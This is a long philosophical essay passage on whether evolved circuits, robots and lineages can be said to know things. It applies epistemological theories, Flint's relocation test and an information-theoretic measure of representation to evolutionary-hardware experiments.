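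Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel told passers-by at the University of Wisconsin a similar story. Kate has memorized a date for an exam, but she panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. Her mind goes blank, and she writes the correct year, 1603, as a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Across five stories of this kind, the figures were 77% for knowledge and 41% for belief. In a version where Kate wrote the wrong year, 1613, 27% attributed belief to her. This suggests people were not avoiding "believes" merely because "knows" was also true.

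Rose and Schaffer reply that "believes" can mean either consciously endorsing something or having the information available, as a sleeping person still believes that 7 + 5 = 12. On their view, panic stops Kate from believing in the first sense but only masks her belief in the second, much as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the second sense, people's answers again fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

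Whichever side is right, the case does little to show that the products of selection have knowledge. Both sides say that Kate knows the date because studying left a trace in her memory that guided what she wrote. Radford's own slogan was "He remembers, so he knows." A student who had never studied and wrote 1603 because her phone number ended in those digits would not have known the date. Kate's trace also has content, since a misprint in her textbook would have left her with a false memory. She therefore represents the date, even though she lacks confidence and perhaps belief.

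Kate's memory is about the date in particular. Once she calmed down, she could use it to work out whether the queen outlived Shakespeare. Someone might compare the robot to her, since the sloping floor left a trace in its genome, just as the textbook left one in Kate, and the robot gets its "answer" right with no confidence at all. But the robot's longer strides could equally be the trace of a weak left motor, and nothing in the robot uses them as a record of either.

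### Whether know-how is a way round

The argument from belief is about knowing that something is so, and perhaps a product of selection has know-how instead. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks the "intellectualist legend", the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule first and then follow it. He points out that a wit can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to state any rule for joking. He also argues that the view leads to an infinite regress, because considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. On this view, a man about to rescue a swimmer must first think of a suitable maxim rather than, say, a recipe. To do that intelligently, he must first consider another maxim about which maxims to consider, and so on, so he could never begin the rescue. Ryle concludes that a skill is a disposition, or a complex of dispositions.

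In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject this, arguing that know-how is a kind of knowing that something is so. On their account, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of moving, that it is a way for her to swim, and thinks of it in the practical manner of someone who could act on it. They answer the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact before acting on it. For example, most of us open doors without thinking about the fact that turning the handle will work.

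Stanley and Williamson also deny that know-how is the same as ability. A ski instructor may know how to do a jump that he cannot do himself, and a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) thinks that they give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Ryle's defenders can say that the pianist has kept her ability and lost only the means of exercising it, as a swimmer does in a desert. The instructor is harder for them to explain if he was never able to do the jump.

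If Stanley and Williamson are right, know-how is knowledge of a fact and so requires belief, which means that appealing to it doesn't avoid the argument. Even if Ryle is right, a circuit needs the right kind of ability to have know-how. Thompson's circuit has an ability in some sense, since it reliably separates the two tones. But Ryle points out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, and we don't call either of them intelligent. He reserves that word for performers who apply standards as well as meeting them. They are ready to "detect and correct lapses", to build on their successes and to learn from other people. Minds Online similarly lists flexibility among the features that make know-how practical, along with its role in intentional action.

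Without the requirement, know-how would be so common that even a sieve would know how to sort stones. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. Another reason for the requirement is that know-how should make it possible to do something badly, which a river does not do when it floods a village. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle later wrote that our actions can succeed or fail, unlike our mere reactions.

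Thompson noticed the dips in his circuit's output on the hot chip, but nothing in the circuit detected or corrected them. Like the circuit, the wit can't state a rule, but he can tell when a joke has fallen flat and try a different one. So what disqualifies the circuit from knowing is its inability to detect or correct its own lapses, rather than its inability to state a rule.

Some simple machines, such as Watt's governor, make corrections. The governor corrects an engine's speed but cannot correct its own method, so on the moon, where gravity is weaker, it would hold the engine at the wrong speed indefinitely.

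The genetic algorithm comes closer to Ryle's description than the circuit does. It compares results with a standard, discards failures and builds on successes, which is how Thompson's population adapted to a new part of the chip. But the algorithm has no way to detect flaws in its standard. For example, a person had to discover that Layzell's radios were not proper oscillators.

Even if we generously say that the algorithm knows how to improve circuits, it need not know about the chip's stray capacitance, just as a cyclist need not know mechanics.

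### Accounts that let animals know things

A dog can see that there is a rabbit in the garden without having a view about the reliability of its eyes. Several accounts of knowledge allow for such cases because they don't require a knower to be able to reflect on her grounds. These accounts might seem to allow that circuits can have knowledge too.

Reliabilism connects knowledge with reliable ways of getting things right. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*). In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) develops a reliabilist account of perception. He thinks the concept of knowledge has its roots in "telling things apart", as when an animal distinguishes predators from prey. He adds that knowers generally need not know which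 cues they use.

Goldman's account doesn't require knowers to reflect on their cues, which sounds promising for the tone discriminator, a circuit that tells two tones apart by means that even Thompson could not identify. But the account still concerns beliefs, and therefore representations. Williamson connects discrimination and knowledge more tightly. On his view, to discriminate two rods in length is to come to know that their lengths differ. But he has in mind someone who recognizes the difference. A sieve separates stones by width without recognizing anything, so we can't infer that the circuit knows something merely because engineers call it a discriminator.

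His starting point also counts against knowledge of background features. The circuit distinguishes tones but never had to distinguish capacitances. Using capacitance to sort tones does not amount to knowing about capacitance, just as using one's eyes does not amount to knowing about the retina.

Goldman first proposed his reliabilism in a 1975 paper on innate knowledge, where selection plays a more direct role. Carruthers, in *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*, observes that if knowledge is justified true belief, an innate belief can be innate knowledge only if its justification is also innate. A reliabilist can look instead at the process that produced the belief, which could be natural selection. Suppose some chicks hatch believing that hawks are dangerous, and survive more often because the belief is true. Their descendants might then know this before they ever see a hawk. Selection would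 be a source of the chicks' knowledge without knowing anything itself. But this account requires selection to produce a belief, and in the walking robot it produced only a pattern of strides.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence, and reflective knowledge also requires some grasp of why the belief's source is trustworthy. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust of wind blows a skillful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is both skillful and accurate, but not accurate because of the archer's skill. A competently formed belief that is true only through similar luck is not animal knowledge.

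Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argues that Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge cannot serve the purpose Sosa gives it, while Carter and McKenna think that Sosa can answer him. They disagree about what reflection adds. On Sosa's account, animal knowledge, the lower grade, is still a kind of belief, so it requires representation even though it does not require reflection.

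Kornblith regards knowledge as a natural kind, like water or gold, and thinks we should study it in the world instead of examining our concept of it. He starts with biologists who study animal behavior. When a predator approaches its nest, a piping plover may drag a wing as if it were broken and lead the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that the birds watch the intruder and adjust the display if it doesn't follow. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Kornblith argues that such researchers are speaking literally when they say that animals know things, because knowledge helps explain what the animals do. He concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

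The Harvard course handout *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007) raises several doubts about Kornblith's account. If the explanations need only true beliefs from reliable sources, calling those beliefs knowledge may add nothing. Animal and human knowledge might also be two different kinds. Finally, Kornblith moves quickly from animals that process information to animals that form beliefs. This last point matters most for circuits, many of which process information. We may need to mention what a plover believes about a fox to explain why it turns back, but we can explain why a circuit's output rises without mentioning beliefs.

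According to Kornblith, natural selection has kept the capacities that give animals true beliefs because true beliefs help animals meet their needs. Selection has also kept fins because they help meet a need, but a fin is neither true nor false, so it does not belong to the kind he describes.

Millikan's account of knowledge makes selection more central. Roughly, a true belief is knowledge if the process that produced it worked in the way, and in the kind of circumstances, for which it was selected. The animal doesn't need to know what those circumstances are. This account again requires representation but not reflection, though Millikan's theory of representation is undemanding enough to count honeybee dances as representations. Nobody has established that any cells in Thompson's circuit use a state that correlates with the tone. If some do, someone who thought such a state was enough like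 a belief could say that the circuit knows which tone is playing, but the circuit would still have no state that represents the capacitance.

### Being right by luck

A true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck, so a circuit that does represent the tone may still not know which tone is playing. In a famous example from Goldman, Henry sees a real barn from the road. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, any of which he would have mistaken for a real barn. Goldman says we are strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

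Suppose a tone-sorting circuit gets its timing from the radio waves of a neighboring PC. The circuit puts out 5 volts for the high tone and 0 volts for the low one when the PC is on, but 5 volts for both when the PC is off. If someone turns the PC on and off every hour, a correct output of 5 volts resembles Henry's belief, because the circuit would have given the same output for the low tone an hour later. If the PC runs day and night in a locked room, the comparison is much weaker, because the circuit could not easily go wrong.

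Temperature raises the same difficulty in a less tidy form. Thompson's circuit made errors outside the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Suppose that such a circuit is always right within its range and right 80% of the time outside it. In a laboratory that stays within the range 95% of the time, it will be right

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99

of the time. In a garden shed that stays within the range only 40% of the time, it will be right

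0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.88

of the time. The circuit is the same in both places, so a reliabilist has to say which place sets the standard.

Millikan can answer by appealing to history. The normal conditions for a device are those in which its ancestors did what they were selected for, and Millikan stresses that devices sometimes have to work in other conditions. For Thompson's circuit, normal conditions include the laboratory temperatures during the run. A correct output on a freezing night in the shed would not be knowledge, however often the circuit happened to be right there. A drawback of this answer is that the circuit's coin-toss twin has no ancestors, and therefore no normal conditions, so it could not know which tone was playing. A reliabilist who looks only at present performance would treat the two circuits alike.

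Critics may say that history is not enough, because the circuit cannot check whether conditions are normal. A driver who runs into fog notices that she can't see and slows down, but Thompson's circuit has no output to signal that it is too cold for its answer to be reliable.

But all knowledge depends on conditions that the knower has not checked. Even in an ordinary district, Henry's eyes would mislead him if the air bent light in strange ways, and he has never tested the air. *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, a review of Kornblith's later work in the BJPS Review of Books, makes a similar point about inference. Someone who has seen one marine iguana may safely generalize about the species, but someone who sees Barack Obama at Heathrow doesn't expect to see him there on every trip. On Kornblith's view, our minds work on the assumption that some parts of the world are uniform and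 others are not. We tend to form accurate beliefs as long as that assumption is true, whether or not we have examined it.

Requiring the knower to check every condition would also lead to a regress. Henry could test the light with a meter, but then he would need to test the meter, and the battery in the tester. So the circuit's failure to check the PC or the temperature cannot by itself show that it doesn't know which tone is playing.

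This reply defends the claim that knowledge can depend on a condition, but it doesn't show that the knower knows about that condition. A small child who sees a barn through clear air can know that it is a barn without knowing anything about how air affects light. The reply may therefore support the claim that the circuit knows about the tone, but it doesn't support the claim that the circuit knows about the PC, the temperature or the capacitance.

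People can also check some conditions when they have a reason to. If someone tells Henry about the fake barns, he can walk round to the back of one. On Sosa's view, a creature without any such ability could still have animal knowledge, but not reflective knowledge. An engineer could give the circuit a limited form of this ability by adding a temperature sensor and selecting for circuits that output a 2.5-volt warning whenever the chip is too cold. The temperature would then be a tracked feature. The new circuit might have some claim to know that the chip was too cold, but only because it now had a state that responded to the temperature and could be wrong about it.

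## Physical tests for knowledge and what they say about the cases

Epistemologists usually begin with someone who has beliefs and ask which of those beliefs are knowledge. This approach is hard to apply to a circuit, which may have no beliefs. Flint begins with matter instead. He imagines a sealed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about. Someone points to one corner and claims that knowledge is accumulating there, and Flint asks what that claim means physically.

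For Flint, a definition of knowledge may not assume that the container holds any agents or computers, and it has to cover everything that can steer the future toward a goal. He wants a definition that would have practical use. If a robot vacuum cleaner had learned a lot about human psychology, he would like to discover this by examining the machine, since its answers to questions might be deceptive. He also counts natural selection, along with culture and cognition, as a process that accumulates knowledge, and he locates the knowledge from natural selection in genomes, so a good definition would have to work for lineages as well as brains. He tried four definitions in 2021 and considers all of them failures.

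### Four definitions and their counterexamples

The simplest definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to look more like its surroundings. A sheet of paper does this when someone draws on it the position of every crate in the container. But the definition fails if the same plan is stored as a file in a computer's memory. The memory chip would look nothing like a floor plan, although the computer could use the file to send a robot to the right crate.

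The mutual information between a computer's memory and a crate's position doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the position. To measure it, we would set up the container many times with the crate in different places, let the computer search for the crate, and record the state of its memory. If the crate is equally often in each of eight places, and the memory always ends in a different state for each place, the memory carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the crate's position.

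The trouble is that almost everything carries information about its surroundings. Light that bounces off the crate also hits the walls and leaves tiny changes in them. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth, whose surface gathers an enormous amount of information about human affairs in this way. When one commenter accepted this consequence, another asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The first answered that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing connects it with that fact.

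Flint next counts only the information in what he calls a digital abstraction layer. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, 1 and 0. Someone who knows which group every cell is in can predict which group each will be in next, without knowing where any electron is. The marks that light leaves on a rock do not fall into groups like this.

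A video camera is a counterexample to defining knowledge as mutual information. It stores everything in digital form, so by this definition it would know more than a person who forgets most of what she sees but works out from it how things behave. The definition also leaves out what is gained by processing information. Suppose a computer turns a thousand hours of film of a coastline into a one-page chart. The chart cannot carry more information about the coast than the film did, because the computer received nothing new from the coast while drawing it. A sailor would still much rather have the chart.

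The last definition, which concerns the effect of knowledge on action, is that a system accumulates knowledge as its success comes to depend more and more on the world being one particular way. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint describes a computer that has to find a satellite and send it a message, with only enough power to transmit once. If the satellite could be in any of ten places, the computer might start with an 80% chance of eventually reaching it, wherever it is. Just before transmission, the chance might be 99% if the satellite is where the computer has aimed and almost zero if it is anywhere else.

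This is close to exploiting a feature, but not the same. The walking robot's success depends on the slope of its floor, but no more after an hour of walking than at the start, so the robot accumulates nothing. The dependence grew earlier, during the search that turned random gaits into a lopsided one, so if anything accumulated knowledge of the slope, the lineage did.

### The relocation test

To make this idea testable, Flint compares two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of each bend as it approaches, and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, turns a little and carries on. Just as each kart enters a right-hand bend, someone freezes the world and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The kart with the camera has already begun to set up for a right turn, so it takes the left-hand bend worse than it would have after a normal approach. The other kart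 bumps its way round just as it would have after a normal approach.

The test is to move a system suddenly into a new environment and compare it with one that was there from the start:

loss = score of the system that started there − score of the system just moved there.

Flint would repeat this for many environments similar to the original. The greater the loss, the more knowledge the system had accumulated about the place it came from. For example, if the kart with the camera normally scores 90 on left-hand bends and 60 after a swap, its loss is 30. If the other kart scores 40 both times, its loss is 0. The test measures how much difference a system's past makes, not how well it drives.

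It also handles recordings better than mutual information does. Suppose the bumping kart carries a hard drive that stores the readings of many sensors. This kart now has more information about the track than the kart with the camera, but it bumps round the new bend as before, so its loss is still 0.

Flint's counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coast. The ship sinks before anybody uses the chart, so comparing performances would not reveal the knowledge. Flint still thinks it would be strange to deny that there was knowledge on board. One commenter sees no great problem, since the ship acquired information and then lost it. Flint replies that if knowledge depends on the actions that follow from it, the ship never had knowledge and so could not have lost it.

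The test can also count something as knowledge when it isn't. A kart that has driven through mud may do worse on a dry track than one that started there, because its tires are dirty, and the test would count the mud as knowledge. The test would also miss knowledge that is useful everywhere. If a kart adjusts to its own brakes during the first few laps, it keeps this adjustment on the next track, so the move does not hurt its performance.

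Flint considers a similar case, in which someone from a community without technology learns to use a search engine. This skill helps in a wide range of situations and does harm only where search engines give false answers. The relocation test would detect such learning only if the tester thought to include a world with misleading search engines.

### Who could use the chart

Several commenters try to account for the lost chart by asking who could use it. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Charlie Steiner suggests that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect the world to contain people who can read maps. He adds that anyone who tried to predict this from the chart's atoms alone, without modeling the possible readers, would get odd results.

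Another commenter argues that the chart and the kart's hard drive should get the same verdict, because someone could take out the hard drive and study the recordings, just as someone could have boarded the ship and read the chart. The difference is how much computation it takes to use them to decide where to steer, which is little for a chart and much more for raw sensor data.

A commenter under Flint's overview tried to measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If x is the location of an object and r is the state of a region that may hold knowledge about it, the proposal is

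knowledge in r about x = K(x) − K(x | r),

where K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives r as input. The commenter soon had second thoughts. A short program can take a very long time to run, so its length doesn't measure the work of turning sensor data into a chart. The average of this quantity is also close to ordinary mutual information, which brings back the earlier problems.

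The most detailed repair makes knowledge relative to an agent. A region R contains knowledge about X for an agent A to the extent that A can adjust its behavior to X by observing R and not X itself. R might be the chart, X the shape of the coast and A the helmsman. The helmsman is using the chart's knowledge of the coast to reach a village on time if four conditions hold:

- Changing the chart would change how he steers.
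- If he ignored the chart, he would reach the village in fewer circumstances.
- If he could see the coast as well as the chart, this would help him only a little.
- If he ignored the chart, seeing the coast would help him a lot.

The last two conditions make the chart a substitute for seeing the coast. The commenter left the definition unfinished, because settling the case of the sunken chart requires saying what the helmsman *could* use. The helmsman might be on the other side of the world, with no reason to go near this coast.

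Neither Flint nor his commenters discuss evolved circuits, but these conditions help assess Thompson's chip. Here the agent is the chip, R is the string of 1,800 bits that configures it, and X is the chip's stray capacitance. The first two conditions hold, because changing the string changes what the chip does, and without the string the chip would not separate the tones. But the string cannot substitute for a measurement of the capacitance. If someone erased the string and gave the chip exact figures for the capacitance of every wire, no part of the chip could use them. An engineer might be able to use the figures, but she could not get them from the string.

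### Information beyond the sensors

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, had earlier proposed a measure of representation as the information about relevant features of the environment that a system's internal states contain beyond what is in its sensors. They argue that a digital camera does not represent the scene in front of it, because its internal state merely copies what came in through its sensor. They think Brooks's robots without maps are limited to tasks that don't require past information or other knowledge of the context.

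Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state, which for them includes the outputs. Their measure is equivalent to

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

Here H(E | S) is the average uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings, and H(E | S, M) is what remains for someone who also knows the internal state. R is therefore the number of bits that the internal state adds to the sensor readings. (This R is a quantity, unlike the region R in the commenter's definition.)

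The robot that passes a lamp on its way to a fork is a one-bit example. E is the lamp's color, which is red or green with equal probability, and M is the position of the switch inside the robot.

| Situation | Uncertainty given the sensors | Uncertainty given the sensors and the switch | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| At the fork, switch always right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
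| At the fork, switch right 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| At the fork, switch always wrong | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| At the fork, lamp always red | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

R is zero beside the lamp because the sensors already show the color. At the fork, the sensors no longer show it, and the switch supplies the missing bit.

A switch that is always wrong has the same R as one that is always right, because an observer who knew about the fault could still work out the color. But the robot would turn the wrong way every time. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations can misrepresent, but we can't tell from R alone when one does. We also need to know how the robot uses the switch, or what selection favored it for.

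R can also be positive when an internal state holds information about the wrong thing. Suppose a lamp hangs on either the left or the right wall, and a robot points its camera at one wall at random and records which one. Nobody could tell from the record alone where the lamp is, but someone who also has the picture can, since it shows either a lamp or a bare wall. R is therefore one bit, even though the robot has recorded only its own movement.

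A camera that keeps old pictures is a further problem. If a crate was in view an hour ago and is now out of sight, the recording adds information about the crate to what the camera currently shows. R would then be positive for Flint's video camera. It would also be positive for the ship's chart, if the coast is out of sight and we count the chart as part of the ship's internal state. By the relocation test, neither has knowledge. This supports the commenter who thought the chart and the recording should get the same verdict.

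### Agents that catch falling blocks

Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents with a genetic algorithm to test whether R rises over the course of evolution. Each agent moves along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid whose left and right edges join. Blocks two or four squares wide fall one at a time, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-square gap in the middle. It can tell the block's size from only three of the eight possible readings, so it needs memory to compare readings from at least two moments.

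To calculate R, the researchers described the environment with four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

They evolved two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. One kind was a neural network, whose gates add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a value between −1 and 1. The other was a "Markov brain", built in this experiment from logic gates that work on 1s and 0s. They ran the genetic algorithm 200 times for each kind, with 100 candidates and 10,000 generations per run. Every candidate faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Each correct decision multiplied its score for selection by 1.1, and each wrong one divided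 it by 1.1.

Average success and average R rose over the generations for both kinds of controller. Eighteen of the 200 Markov-brain runs produced a perfect controller, while the best neural network made the right decision for 77 of the 80 blocks. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R tended to be more successful (a rank correlation of 0.55). The neural networks showed no such tendency (a correlation of −0.10, which could easily have been due to chance).

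Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks' gates make it harder to store information about the environment. They also mention an earlier experiment with fixed wiring, in which success rose while R stayed roughly constant, so R is not a general measure of how well adapted a controller is. But the experiment shows that selection on a task that needs memory can produce internal states that hold information the sensors no longer provide.

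Other measurements suggest that the Markov brains used this information. After an initial rise, the sensor readings became less useful for predicting a Markov brain's next move. R was also higher for the environment two steps earlier than for the present environment, which fits a task that requires readings from different moments. But the researchers could not easily explain how the controllers worked, even after writing out logical rules for one perfect Markov brain. One reason was that several nodes together often carried the information about a single fact.

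They conclude that selection produced the capacity to represent, while the representations form during each agent's life. The genome may specify a controller that can register a block's direction, but not the direction of any particular block. These agents would probably also show a loss on Flint's relocation test. If someone replaced a block halfway down with one moving the other way, an agent that had registered the old direction would be at a disadvantage compared with one that had followed the new block from the start.

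### Features that never vary

Neither Flint nor Marstaller and colleagues apply their tests to Thompson's circuit, Layzell's radio or Sober's toy. The verdicts below are inferences from their definitions and the experimenters' reports.

The stray capacitance of Thompson's chip stayed constant during the run, so its entropy was 0 bits. Mutual information between two things cannot exceed the entropy of either, and R cannot exceed the entropy of E. So neither the circuit nor the population could carry any information about the capacitance, however much the circuit depended on it. This follows from the definitions alone. If knowledge of a background feature exists, an information measure taken only under the original conditions will not detect it.

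Suppose we extend the comparison to eight equally common kinds of chip, so that the kind of chip has an entropy of 3 bits. If an engineer loads Thompson's final string onto all of them, the string still carries no information about the chip, because it is the same every time. If she instead runs the whole search separately on each kind, the resulting strings may differ. They would carry the full 3 bits if an expert could always tell from a string which kind of chip it evolved on. As with fins from different liquids, though, those 3 bits are a property of the comparison across searches, not of any one circuit.

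The engineer would also have to run several searches on each kind of chip. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, so two searches would almost certainly end with different strings even on identical chips. With only one search per kind, each of the eight strings would appear to identify its kind of chip perfectly, even if the strings were random.

The comparison can also include other rooms. If the PCs were on in half of the rooms, their state (on or off) would have an entropy of 1 bit. The radio's output over a few milliseconds would probably carry most of that bit, because without the PCs there would be no signal to amplify. But the presence of working PCs would then be a tracked feature, whereas in the original laboratory it was a background feature.

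The tone was a tracked feature from the start. The input at any single instant doesn't show which tone is playing, but the output of the finished circuit does. If the tones are equally common and the output is always right, R is 1 bit. In the radio case, someone who knew the voltage on the aerial would learn little more about the signal's present strength from the output, so R is close to 0 unless the transistors retain some trace of the recent signal.

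Under Flint's definition, however, knowledge requires a digital layer, and the evolved circuit probably lacks one, so it would not know even the tone. Engineers designed Thompson's chip to have such a layer, but the evolved circuit has no clock and depends on the exact timing of its signals, so knowing which cells are at 1 and which are at 0 is probably not enough to predict what they will do next. If it is not enough, the working circuit has no digital layer. The memory that holds the configuration is digital, but its 1,800 bits stay the same while the circuit runs.

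Sober's toy shows that R can be positive for a feature that a system does not sort by. Suppose the toy holds equal numbers of large red, medium yellow and small green balls, and the level at which a ball comes to rest counts as the toy's internal state. After a good shake, the level gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about the ball's size. The toy has no sensors, so R is also 1.58 bits. But the level indicates the ball's color just as reliably, so R is 1.58 bits for color too, although the toy sorts only by size. If someone painted the balls at random, R would fall to about zero for color and stay the same for size.

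### Moving a circuit and moving its lineage

The relocation test can be informative about a feature that stayed constant during selection, because the experimenter supplies the variation by moving the system, but it is easy to misapply. When Thompson moved his fittest circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. This comparison between the old place and the new one shows that the circuit exploited something about the old place. Flint's test instead compares two systems in the new place, one just moved there and one that was there from the start. For a finished circuit, both systems are the same string on the same silicon. They would do equally badly, so the loss is 0, and the circuit has accumulated no knowledge of its silicon.

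The circuit does show a brief loss when the tone changes. Its output cannot be right immediately, because it takes part of a cycle for the new frequency to show in the input. A circuit that had been receiving the new tone all along would already have the right output.

The lineage is different because its genomes changed over thousands of generations. Here we compare a population that evolved in the old corner and then moved with one that evolved in the new region for just as long. Thompson did not run the second population, but it would probably have reached a nearly perfect score, as the first did in its own corner. The loss would then be about 7% for the circuit that was fittest before the move, so by this standard the lineage had accumulated some knowledge of its corner. But the loss almost disappears if we use the best circuit in the moved population, which came within 0.1% of perfect.

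Both ways of scoring are valid, but they measure different losses. A genetic algorithm rescores the whole population in each generation, so it would have found the better circuit at once. The 0.1% is therefore the better measure of what the search lost by the move. A customer who took only the champion and used it in the new region would have lost 7%.

The moved population also had an advantage that the test doesn't account for. It performed perfectly again after 100 generations, whereas the original search took about 4,100 generations to get from random strings to an output without spikes. Much of what selection had built up was presumably useful in both places, like the kart's adjustment to its brakes. To measure this advantage, an experimenter could start a random population in the new region and see how far it lagged behind the moved one.

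The finished radio would fail in a room without PCs or another source of a suitable signal, whether it had just arrived or was first switched on there, so its loss would be 0. Bird and Layzell do not report moving the radio's lineage to such a room. A population that had evolved there might have produced a real oscillator, as ten of Layzell's runs did, so the moved population would probably do worse than that one at first. Sober's toy has no lineage, and it would sort new balls as well as an unused toy would.

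| Device and feature | R in the original conditions | Relocation test on the finished device | Relocation test on the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober's toy: size of a ball | 1.58 bits | No accumulated knowledge | No lineage |
| Sober's toy: color of a ball | 1.58 bits | No accumulated knowledge | No lineage |
| Thompson's circuit: tone | 1 bit | Brief knowledge, lost soon after the tone changes | Untested |
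| Thompson's circuit: its part of the chip | 0 bits | No accumulated knowledge | Some by the former champion's score, almost none by the best score in the population |
| Evolved radio: strength of the signal | Close to 0 bits | Little or none | Untested |
| Evolved radio: presence of working PCs | 0 bits | No accumulated knowledge | Untested, but probably some |

The two tests give different results for the toy because R does not require the past to affect what a system does next. The level of a ball carries information about its size, but the toy sorts the next ball in the same way regardless.

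Only the lineages get any credit for knowledge of a background feature, and even there the test doesn't establish what the knowledge is about. Thompson's 7% could reflect differences in capacitance, delay or something that nobody measured. As with the muddy tires, a loss after a move shows only that the past left an effect that doesn't suit the new place. To show that the lineage had knowledge of the silicon, one would have to explain why its genomes are more like the helmsman's chart than like the mud.
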